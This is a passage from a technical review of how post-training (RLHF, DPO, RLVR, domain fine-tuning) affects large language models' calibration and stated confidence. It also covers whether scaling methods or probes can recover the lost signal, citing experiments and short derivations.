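Direct measurements of collapse in long replies are harder to interpret. In 2024 experiments with Llama 2 7B, Xiao and colleagues found that even before any RLHF, the reference model nearly always gave one reply in a pair almost all of the probability. They suspect that length is responsible, since a longer reply multiplies more token probabilities, which makes it far less likely. Their reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even.

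### Rewards for confident wording

Reward models also affect the confidence a model expresses in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for "high" and from 0 to 3 for "low", so the scores carried no information about quality.

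The table shows how often each of three models preferred the worse of two answers, first without scores and then with a high score on the worse answer and a low score on the better one. The last two columns show how often each model preferred the high-scoring one of two copies of the same answer. The first two models are reward models of the kind RLHF uses. The third is a chat model trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward.

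| Model | Worse answer preferred, no scores | Worse answer preferred, scores favour it | High score preferred on better answer | High score preferred on worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8% | 59% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 17% | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 25% | 36% | 60% | 59% |

It is reasonable to prefer a high confidence score on the better answer, but a low score suits a bad answer better. ArmoRM preferred the high-scoring copy of the better answer 2,884 times to 89, but it also preferred the high-scoring copy of the worse answer (last column) 2,598 times to 374. Tulu 2 DPO had a much weaker bias toward high scores, but it made almost no distinction between good and bad answers when it compared scores.

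Whether the bias reaches the trained model is less clear. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and tested the models' stated confidence on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They say that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but ECE rose in 11 of their 24 comparisons with the SFT models and fell in 13.

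The result is probably mixed because the ordinary training prompts contained no request for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to reward, and because the SFT models were already very overconfident. On school arithmetic without written reasoning, the Llama model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.86, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100%.

The team also ran PPO with a request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the bias could affect training. Average ECE rose from 0.35 to 0.40 for Llama and barely changed for Mistral. On some tasks, the Llama model's AUROC fell to 0.5, which is chance level.

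They then kept those prompts and swapped in a reward model retrained to reward high confidence scores on better answers and low confidence scores on worse ones. ECE was lower in all 24 comparisons, which is strong evidence that the reward shapes a model's stated confidence. The comparisons don't measure the harm from the original bias, though, because the new reward model did more than remove that bias. It also rewarded low confidence on bad answers.

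In ordinary chat, models rarely state their confidence as a number and instead express doubt with phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had an openly available reward model score replies to questions about capital cities, using only the opening words of each reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. None of the replies contained an answer, so correctness could not explain the differences.

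The increase in confidence probably comes from the people who label the data. In the human comparisons behind that reward model, Zhou and colleagues found that hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. Plain text also beat emphatic text, so the labellers disliked hedging but did not prefer emphasis. Their dislike of hedging is enough to make a model sound more certain, because readers treat a plain answer as a confident one. In the same study, participants relied on plain and emphatic answers about equally often, nearly 90% of the time.

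These differences are small, and labellers may have been right to prefer some of the unhedged answers, because people tend to hedge when they are unsure and hedged answers may be wrong more often. The counts don't show whether labellers disliked hedging or bad answers. But the reward model seems to have learned to penalise hedging itself, since it gave hedges lower scores even when there was no answer to judge.

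The stage at which models start to sound more confident also mostly fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and found that the base and SFT versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four popular SFT datasets and found that most expressed certainty in three of them. Training on those examples could make a model sound confident before any training on rewards.

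### Why cross-entropy loss protects calibration and rewards don't

The pretraining objective corrects bad probabilities. Reward training lacks this correction, which the theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues describes, so a biased reward does more damage than it otherwise would.

Take all the texts a model might write in reply to a question and group them by the answer they give. Let $c$ be the total probability of the largest group, which is the model's confidence, and let $a$ be its accuracy on questions where it has that confidence. Now make a simple edit: multiply the probability of every text in the largest group by $e^{t}$ and rescale so that everything sums to 1. The new confidence is

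$$c_t = \frac{c\,e^{t}}{1-c+c\,e^{t}},$$

and the average cross-entropy loss changes by

$$\Delta L(t) = \log(1-c+c\,e^{t}) - a\,t.$$

The slope of this change is $c_t - a$, the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a negative $t$ lowers the loss, while a positive $t$ lowers it if the model is underconfident. An edit can therefore lower the loss unless confidence equals accuracy.

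The theorem covers all confidence levels at once. Let $\tau$ be any rule that chooses $t$, between −1 and 1, from the model's confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule lowers its cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when no such rule lowers the loss by much.

For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best edit is $t = -0.44$, which lowers its confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

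The same edit has a very different effect on a reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and there are only two possible answers. The model's favourite is right 60% of the time, so the other is right 40% of the time, and the expected reward after the edit is

$$0.6\,c_t + 0.4\,(1-c_t).$$

$c_t$ keeps rising until it reaches 1. Cross-entropy loss would move the model from 70% to 60%, but the reward moves it towards 100%. Always giving the likelier answer earns the most reward, but it makes the model's probabilities useless as a measure of confidence.

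Reward training therefore removes the reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't make miscalibration inevitable. The theorem applies to any model, regardless of how it was trained. A chat model can still be calibrated if the KL penalty is strong, if training stops early or if the reward is about as reliable as the update assumes. Nakkiran and colleagues write that their theory "does not preclude" calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, so exceptions such as Llama 3.1 70B don't contradict it.

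The link between calibration and loss is the most secure part of this explanation because it has been proved. The claim that pretraining finds all the easy improvements is an assumption, supported by partial proofs and by the good calibration of most base models on short answers.

### Rewards for correct answers

RLVR's automatic check ignores tone, so confident wording can't earn a higher score, but confidence still rises. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which means it became almost equally confident in all its answers.

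ECE can fall only because accuracy rises, so the team also reported positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
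| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when confidence was measured by token probability but fell when it was measured by stated confidence. Overall ECE fell on both measures. Discrimination worsened on both, and ended up close to chance for stated confidence. Whether RLVR worsened calibration therefore depends on the metric and on how confidence is measured.

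The figures also do not fit together well. As Ma and colleagues define it, PCE is a part of ECE and cannot be larger, yet after training they report a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. They probably averaged PCE over the overconfident answers alone. If so, its rise means that those answers became more overconfident, but not necessarily the model as a whole. The jump in average confidence is harder to reconcile. They say they measured it on AIME24, a set of competition problems, where the trained model was right 42.5% of the time. An average confidence of 0.98 would make ECE at least 0.55 there, but the reported ECE is 0.370. The two results must come from different confidence scores or different questions.

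The evidence that PCE rises is stronger than the evidence for how much it rises. PCE measured by token probability rose on all five maths benchmarks, and in a separate experiment PCE also rose on all three coding benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR leads to overconfidence. For one question, let $\mathcal{Y}^+$ be the set of complete solutions that pass the check. The expected reward is the total probability of that set:

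$$J = \sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^+}\pi(y|x)$$

Their mode-collapse proposition states that, without an explicit entropy term (a bonus for spreading probability over many solutions), any policy that maximizes $J$ puts all of its probability on a single correct solution. The argument is that $J$ is linear in the probabilities, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the space of distributions, where the policy always writes the same solution.

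This proves less than the proposition states. A linear function does reach its maximum at a corner, but it can also reach it elsewhere. If two solutions are correct, a model that writes each of them half the time also earns the full reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows more generally that every distribution over correct solutions is optimal, so reward maximization alone does not favor any of them. Without an entropy term, collapse is therefore possible but not required.

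A KL penalty breaks the tie between policies that earn the same reward. Dymetman proves that as the penalty's weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the old model restricted to correct solutions. In his example, a model gives five solutions probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The limiting policy doubles the probabilities of those three to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so their proportions stay the same. An ideal learner with a small KL penalty would thus stop making mistakes without losing any variety among its correct solutions.

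Real networks may be unable to represent that ideal policy, in which case training must produce a different one. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the same example. One stays close to the ideal proportions but is correct 93% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on a single solution and is correct 98% of the time. When the penalty is weak enough, the second policy is better under the objective. Repeating one reliable solution is an easy way to avoid errors, so a weak penalty can lead to collapse even though the ideal optimum is diverse.

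This argument is theoretical, with small examples, but it fits what researchers see in practice. After RLVR, models tend to solve more problems on the first attempt, but they sometimes solve fewer than the base model when given many attempts per problem. Some developers also drop the KL penalty, so they train on the reward alone.

A model that collapses onto one correct solution to a training question is perfectly calibrated on that question, because it is certain and right. For a maths problem, all the correct solutions usually end in the same final answer, so the model can be completely sure of that answer without any collapse. Overconfidence appears only on new questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a network's probabilities change smoothly with its input, so near-certainty on a training problem carries over to similar ones, even though changing a single number can make the same solution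 wrong. This is a reasonable explanation of how overconfidence could spread, but it doesn't predict how far.

The way GRPO processes rewards may cause some of the overconfidence. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation favours overconfident predictions when the outcome is partly random.

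Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. Each is rewarded with minus its log loss. If the event happens, 0.9 scores better by 0.25. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores worse by 1.10. On average, the accurate prediction, 0.7, scores better by 0.15. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 for the better score and −1 for the worse one. The overconfident prediction, 0.9, then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training reinforces it.

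When the researchers removed the division, the model's predictions were calibrated. Their experiments concern forecasts of uncertain outcomes, so the result does not directly explain the maths results of Ma and colleagues, where each problem has a fixed answer and the reward does not depend on confidence. But it shows that reinforcement learning can produce calibrated predictions, and that one arithmetic step in the algorithm can undo the effect of a reward designed to encourage them.

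## The case that lost calibration can be recovered

Reward training can raise a model's confidence from 70% to 94.5% without erasing the information about which of its answers are likely to be right. On this view, post-training distorts how a model expresses its confidence but leaves that information mostly intact. If training inflates confidence in a regular way, someone who knows the pattern can undo it.

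Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, describe a hypothetical model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. The model is badly calibrated, since an answer at 0.8 is never right, but its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

The idea goes back to a quick experiment by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. Their study was mostly about base models, but they also tested an RLHF model built from them, and its probabilities looked very poorly calibrated. Dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The same number worked for all three, which suggests that training had sharpened the model's probabilities to a similar degree on each.

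Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this adjustment could not fix. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022.

### What rescaling can change

For each possible next token, a language model computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

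$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. Researchers usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers.

Many studies have only one confidence score $p$ per answer. Temperature scaling then divides its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

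$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $q$ is the corrected confidence. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

As long as the slope is positive, the correction keeps answers in the same order of confidence. AUROC depends only on that order, so neither method can change it. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports results for one small model reasoning step by step on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Platt scaling cut the model's ECE from 0.161 to 0.028, and its AUROC stayed at 0.630.

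Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by the model's confidence in its top answer when it acts on all the options of a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.60 on one question and splits the rest evenly among three alternatives. On another question, it gives its top answer 0.52 and a single rival 0.48. At a temperature of 2, the first answer drops to 0.41 and the second only to 0.51, so the second now ranks higher. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC slightly on multiple-choice tests, but the change comes from the other options' probabilities, not from new information.

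### Undoing the reward

In the earlier RLHF example, a small reward advantage multiplied the odds of the model's most likely answer by 7.39, raising its confidence from 0.70 to 0.945. The log-odds rose from 0.847 to 2.847, so dividing them by a temperature of $2.847/0.847 = 3.36$ brings the confidence back to 0.70.

A temperature that corrects one answer doesn't work for answers that started at a different confidence. The table compares two corrections on three answers given the same reward advantage.

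| Before training | After training | After dividing log-odds by 3.36 | After subtracting 2 from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.945 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Temperature scaling moves the three confidences closer together, which leaves the model overconfident in its weakest answer and underconfident in its strongest. Platt scaling can restore all three by subtracting 2 from each answer's log-odds, using a slope of 1 and an offset of −2. A single temperature would restore them exactly if the reward advantage grew in proportion to the original log-odds, so that training favoured an answer more strongly when the model already favoured it. The RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues recalibrated may have been closer to that case.

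Both corrections assume that training affects answers with the same initial confidence in the same way. But a reward model may score some of these answers higher for their length or style, which may be unrelated to whether they are right.

Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.70 and half with 0.90. Training then multiplies the odds corresponding to the confidence by 3.86 for a random half of each group and leaves the rest unchanged. This raises 0.70 to 0.90, so an answer now at 0.90 could have started at either level. A correction that uses only the confidence must give all these answers the same value, and the best choice is 0.80, their average accuracy.

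A flexible enough correction would still make this model perfectly calibrated. It would leave the answers at 0.70 where they are, lower those at 0.90 to 0.80, and return those at 0.97 to 0.90, where they were before training. ECE would be zero, as it was before training. But AUROC would still be 0.617, down from 0.656 before training, and no rescaling could raise it. A low ECE after correction is therefore weak evidence that the original signal survived.

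### Corrections without an answer key

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, which are expensive to obtain in fields such as medicine. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration commonly gets worse when the questions change, so the correction may also fail on other kinds of questions.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature that brings a chat model's probabilities closest to its base model's on unlabelled questions. Using every question makes the chat model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. If there are two options and the base model prefers the other one, it gives the chat model's choice a probability below 50%. No temperature can lower the chat model's confidence in its own choice that far, so these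 questions keep raising the chosen temperature.

Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which the two models agree. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of the chat version of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 from ordinary temperature scaling with labelled questions. So for this model, calibrating with the base model's confidence worked about as well as calibrating with correct answers.

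They also corrected OpenAI's GPT-4o with the base version of Gemma 3 12B, a different company's model. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070. This is useful in practice, but the correction needs little information. A single temperature mostly adjusts overall confidence, and another model's probabilities were enough to set it. The result doesn't show whether GPT-4o's own confidence became less informative during training.

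*BaseCal* (2026) trains a small projection that maps the chat model's final internal state back to the base model's, then uses the base model's output layer to compute a confidence for the chat model's answer. Across five datasets and three model families, its ECE was on average 42.9% lower than that of the best other methods that needed no labels. For this to work, the chat model's internal state must still contain information from which the base model's confidence can be reconstructed. But ECE alone can't show how well the reconstructed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

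### Asking the model for a number

Users of commercial chat models often cannot see token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether users could instead ask a model to state its confidence. They put short factual questions to five chat models and compared the stated confidence with confidence estimated from ten sampled answers, which they used in place of token probabilities.

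Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than confidence measured from samples, and often had less than half the expected calibration error (ECE). On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 when measured from samples and 0.024 when the model stated a probability with its answer.

On harder questions, most of the improvement came from a different prompt, which asked for four guesses and a probability for each. Tian and colleagues took the idea from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The table shows the results for SciQ. The last two columns give the AUC, which is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with those the model is most confident about. Like AUROC, which is a different measure, it is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong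 ones.

| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, one guess | ECE, four guesses | AUC, sampled | AUC, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

ECE fell by more than half in all four models, but AUC barely changed in the two GPT models and got worse in the other two. Part of that decline may come from lower accuracy, since asking for four guesses can also change the answers. Still, the prompt seems to have lowered the models' confidence to a more realistic level without making them better at identifying their own errors.

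Tian and colleagues compared two ways of reading confidence from the same chat model and never measured a base model's stated confidence. Their finding is compatible with the 2026 MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which chat models' stated confidence was less accurate than that of their base models, because stated confidence can be the better of the two readings and still be worse than it was before post-training.

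In the 2026 study, stated percentages from the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly four times the ECE of its token probabilities, the opposite of what the 2023 results of Tian and colleagues suggest. One possible reason is that the studies tested different models. Four of the five models in the 2023 study were large commercial systems, and results were mixed for the only open one, Llama 2 70B Chat. The 2026 study used only open models in these tests, most of them smaller.

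The difference in scoring probably matters more. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model gave, while the MMLU tests scored the model's confidence in each of the four options. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its chosen answers and right 85% of the time, but states 60% confidence in each of the other three options when a researcher presents it as the model's answer. The ECE is 0.05 on the chosen answers alone. It rises to 0.425 with all four options, because three-quarters of the scores are then 60% for answers that are right only 5% of the time.

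The first figure matters to someone who reads one answer with one confidence attached. The second is relevant when the model judges answers it might not have chosen, for example when checking another system's work. Neither study settles whether stated confidence or token probability is better in general. There may be no general answer, since Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt can reverse the comparison.

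### How much of the signal survives

The broadest evidence that chat models still carry a useful signal comes from Plaut and colleagues, who tested 14 of them on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Most were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. However, accuracy correlated with AUROC at 0.83. AUROC was 0.518 for Falcon 7B, close to chance, and 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo.

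A signal like this is useful even without calibrated numbers. Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer when their confidence was below a threshold, and penalised wrong answers in the scoring. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a threshold that substantially improved the scores. The lawyer with a hundred citations could use the same approach to decide which to check first, without needing an exact probability for each.

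Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "only distorts" uncertainty information rather than erases it. Their data support the weaker claim that the better models retain plenty of this information, because they tested no base models and so could not measure how much was there before fine-tuning. Accuracy also doesn't fully explain the differences in AUROC between models. Mixtral 8x7B answered 69% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.616, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 67% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.757. Differences in training might explain that gap.

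Xie and colleagues found that AUROC fell slightly after DPO, and Ma and colleagues found a somewhat larger drop after RLVR. In both cases, token probabilities kept most of their signal about which answers were correct. But training changed some of the answers as well as the confidence, so these comparisons don't isolate the change in the signal.

Training a model specifically to state its confidence more accurately can have the same side effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), standard reinforcement learning for calibration improved ECE and the Brier score but worsened AUROC.

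Information about whether an answer is correct can also be missing from one confidence measure but present in another. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a preference-trained model. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Confidence based on agreement among the answers is 100% for all of these questions, whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each word, still had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

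Post-training causes at least part of the collapse. In a separate comparison, all ten answers agreed on 1% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the chat version. The surviving signal, token entropy, is weak, however. Its AUROC was only 0.52 across all the TruthfulQA questions, and it did worse than chance in half of the 24 categories. It did much better on school arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.724.

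Reinforcement learning can reverse a model's confidence signal, so that lower confidence predicts success. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* reports how well a model's confidence before it starts reasoning predicts whether it will solve a maths problem. The AUROC fell from 0.594 for the starting model, which was already a chat model, to 0.320 after reinforcement learning. The signal is still informative, because reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, but a user would need labelled problems to discover the reversal.

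The same model's confidence in its finished solutions became more useful for choosing among them. When the researchers counted votes from only the most confident 10% of its solutions, accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 57.4% when they counted all of them. This selection made almost no difference for the starting model.

Miao and Ungar call overconfidence a "readout failure", meaning that the model carries information about its accuracy internally but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. They use a probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, then add a vector to its internal activity to push the stated confidence towards that estimate. On competition maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

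This is good evidence of a readout failure, but the models in that test appear to be base models. For chat models, Miao and Ungar show only that vectors taken from the base versions can still change the stated confidence, for example from 11% to 96% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. So the mechanism that sets the stated confidence survives post-training. This isn't evidence that the information about accuracy also survives, because Miao and Ungar found that the two are almost unrelated inside the network.

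### When there is no signal to recover

The hardest case for this position is a study of medical questions. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look up medical documents only when the model seems unsure. This saves time if low confidence indicates that the model needs help.

Researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and measured its confidence as the gap in probability between its top two options.

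| Benchmark | Accuracy without documents | Change with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 0.506 |

Confidence was informative on the two easier benchmarks, where documents made little difference, but no better than chance on the specialist questions, where documents helped most. Other measures did no better on 200 of the specialist questions. AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was about 0.39 for three scores based on token probabilities and for stated confidence, and 0.522 for sampled confidence.

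She and colleagues then tried to correct the confidence scores, but the best AUROC they reached was 0.507, compared with 0.506 for the uncorrected scores. They describe five corrections, but their results list the uncorrected score and four alternatives. Two of the four could not have improved AUROC, because one kept the order of the scores, which left it at 0.506, and another reversed the order, which lowered it to 0.494. The other two could have added information, because they used an estimate of how much each question resembled the licensing exam questions, but they gave 0.503 and 0.507. The failure of these two is stronger evidence against recovery, though it rules out only one kind of extra information.

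The low accuracy also limits what any confidence score could achieve here. Each question has ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right, and the model got 14.8%. If the model could reliably answer about 5% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, nearly two-thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Even a confidence score that perfectly separated the guesses from the other answers would then have an AUROC of only about 0.68. With just 74 correct answers, the margin of error around 0.506 is also large, at roughly 0.07 in either direction.

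The results from five newer and much larger models are harder to explain away. The table shows these results for 200 of the specialist questions, based on the models' stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

By the same reasoning about guesses, a fully self-aware model with any of these accuracies could reach an AUROC above 0.85, but only Qwen3.7-Plus was clearly above chance. These results cover only stated confidence, which tends to separate correct from incorrect answers less well than token probability does, and two of the models were also close to chance on the licensing exam. The models' token probabilities might contain more information about which answers are correct.

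She and her colleagues conclude that the signal is absent, not just miscalibrated. Their results support this for the scores they tested, and temperature or Platt scaling wouldn't help a doctor who used those scores to decide which answers to check. But they tested no base models, so they can't show that post-training removed the signal. A base model's scores might be just as poor at separating right from wrong answers to specialist questions.

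AUROC can therefore show whether post-training rescales the signal or destroys it. The most direct test would have a base model and its chat version rate the same fixed set of answers to the same questions, so that changes in accuracy could not affect the comparison. If AUROC stays the same while ECE rises, a correction can undo the distortion. If AUROC falls, that measure of confidence has lost part of the signal, and a probe of the network's internal activity could show whether the lost part survives elsewhere. On general knowledge and maths, the available before-and-after figures suggest that token probabilities keep most of their signal. For specialist questions like those in MedXpertQA, the comparison with a base model is still missing.

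## The case that domain fine-tuning makes specialist models overconfident

She and colleagues tested general-purpose chat models on specialist medical questions and got poor results. Some researchers expect that training a model on medicine, an obvious response, would make its confidence less reliable. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuned models as often overfitting their new data and becoming overconfident even in wrong answers.

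The claim that domain fine-tuning causes overconfidence needs its own explanation, because domain fine-tuning is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses cross-entropy loss, the same proper scoring rule that is supposed to keep base models calibrated.

### Training on what a model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trace overconfidence to training questions that the model could already answer. They had Llama 3 8B attempt each elementary science question in OpenBookQA several times, then sorted the questions by its success into "known" and "unknown". They built six training sets of equal size, raising the share of known questions from none to all in steps of one-fifth, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set.

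Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, both on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets, one of science exam questions and one of maths problems. Even raising the share from zero to one-fifth made it worse.

This may be because, when the model trained on known questions, its confidence kept climbing after its accuracy on test questions levelled off at about 200 steps. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the model trained on known questions averaged more than 85% confidence on both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions, and rescaling its confidence would not have closed that gap.

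The loss function explains the continued rise. When a model assigns probability $p$ to the right answer, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to that answer's raw score is $-(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ the model already favors the right answer, but the slope is still $-0.1$, so training keeps raising the score. This makes the model more confident on that question without making it more accurate. At $p = 0.2$ the slope is eight times as steep, and training can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

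Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on maths problems, on medical exam questions they had rewritten to require written answers, and in three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The pattern held whether they updated all of a model's weights or used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged.

Some of the effect may come from how the questions were sorted. Suppose a calibrated model is 70% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 of them right. Training with cross-entropy loss on only those 70 pushes its confidence toward 100%. Training on only the other 30 lowers its confidence in its original top answers, since they are all wrong. Training on all 100 would do neither. Every model in the study had already been instruction-tuned and was probably overconfident, so training on questions it got wrong would have improved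 its calibration even if new knowledge had no special benefit.

If known questions harm calibration, deleting them should improve it. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on the science exam questions but worsened on OpenBookQA. Deletion also shrinks the training set, whereas the six mixtures were all the same size, so the size of the set may matter as much as what is in it.

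The table shows the team's results for ordinary fine-tuning on five question sets. Two of these are versions of WinoGrande, a collection of pronoun puzzles, that share the same test but have different numbers of training questions. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Question set | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
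|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 0.205 | 98.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 0.165 | 97.9% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 0.148 | 99.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 0.112 | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 0.095 | 99.6% |

ECE falls steadily as the training sets get larger, but the model seems to have been almost certain of all its answers in all five cases. On WinoGrande, nearly four times as much training data made it more accurate but no less confident. We can't tell from these figures how much fine-tuning changed the model, because they don't include results from before fine-tuning.

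### How a proper loss can produce overconfidence

SFT rewards accurate probabilities only on its training examples, and nobody needs a model's confidence on those.

A model that is right on 70% of a certain kind of two-option medical question and reports 70% confidence has an average log loss of 0.611 on them. If training repeats the same thousand questions until the model has memorized the answers, it can give each correct answer 99%, which cuts the training loss to 0.01. But if it also becomes 99% confident on new questions while still getting only 70% of them right, its loss on those is 1.39, more than double the original loss.

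Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities throughout training, but once the model has memorized an answer, the accurate probability for that answer is close to 1. This is true of known questions from the start, and repeated passes gradually make it true of new ones. The theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't rule out the resulting overconfidence because it applies to loss on test questions, which can rise while training loss falls.

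Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed the effect of repetition early on in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on equal amounts of data from two collections, for three passes each. One was Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from only 175 seed tasks, and the other was OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by thousands of volunteers. Zhu and colleagues then tested the models on next-word prediction, factual recall and MMLU.

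Fine-tuning on Alpaca worsened calibration the most, and almost every extra pass over either dataset made it worse. On MMLU, however, the model was better calibrated after one pass over OpenAssistant than before fine-tuning, but later passes undid the gain. With LoRA, further passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues blame Alpaca's repetitiveness, but they say this is mostly intuition, and the two datasets differ in more than variety. The evidence about repeated training passes is stronger because the data stayed the same across them.

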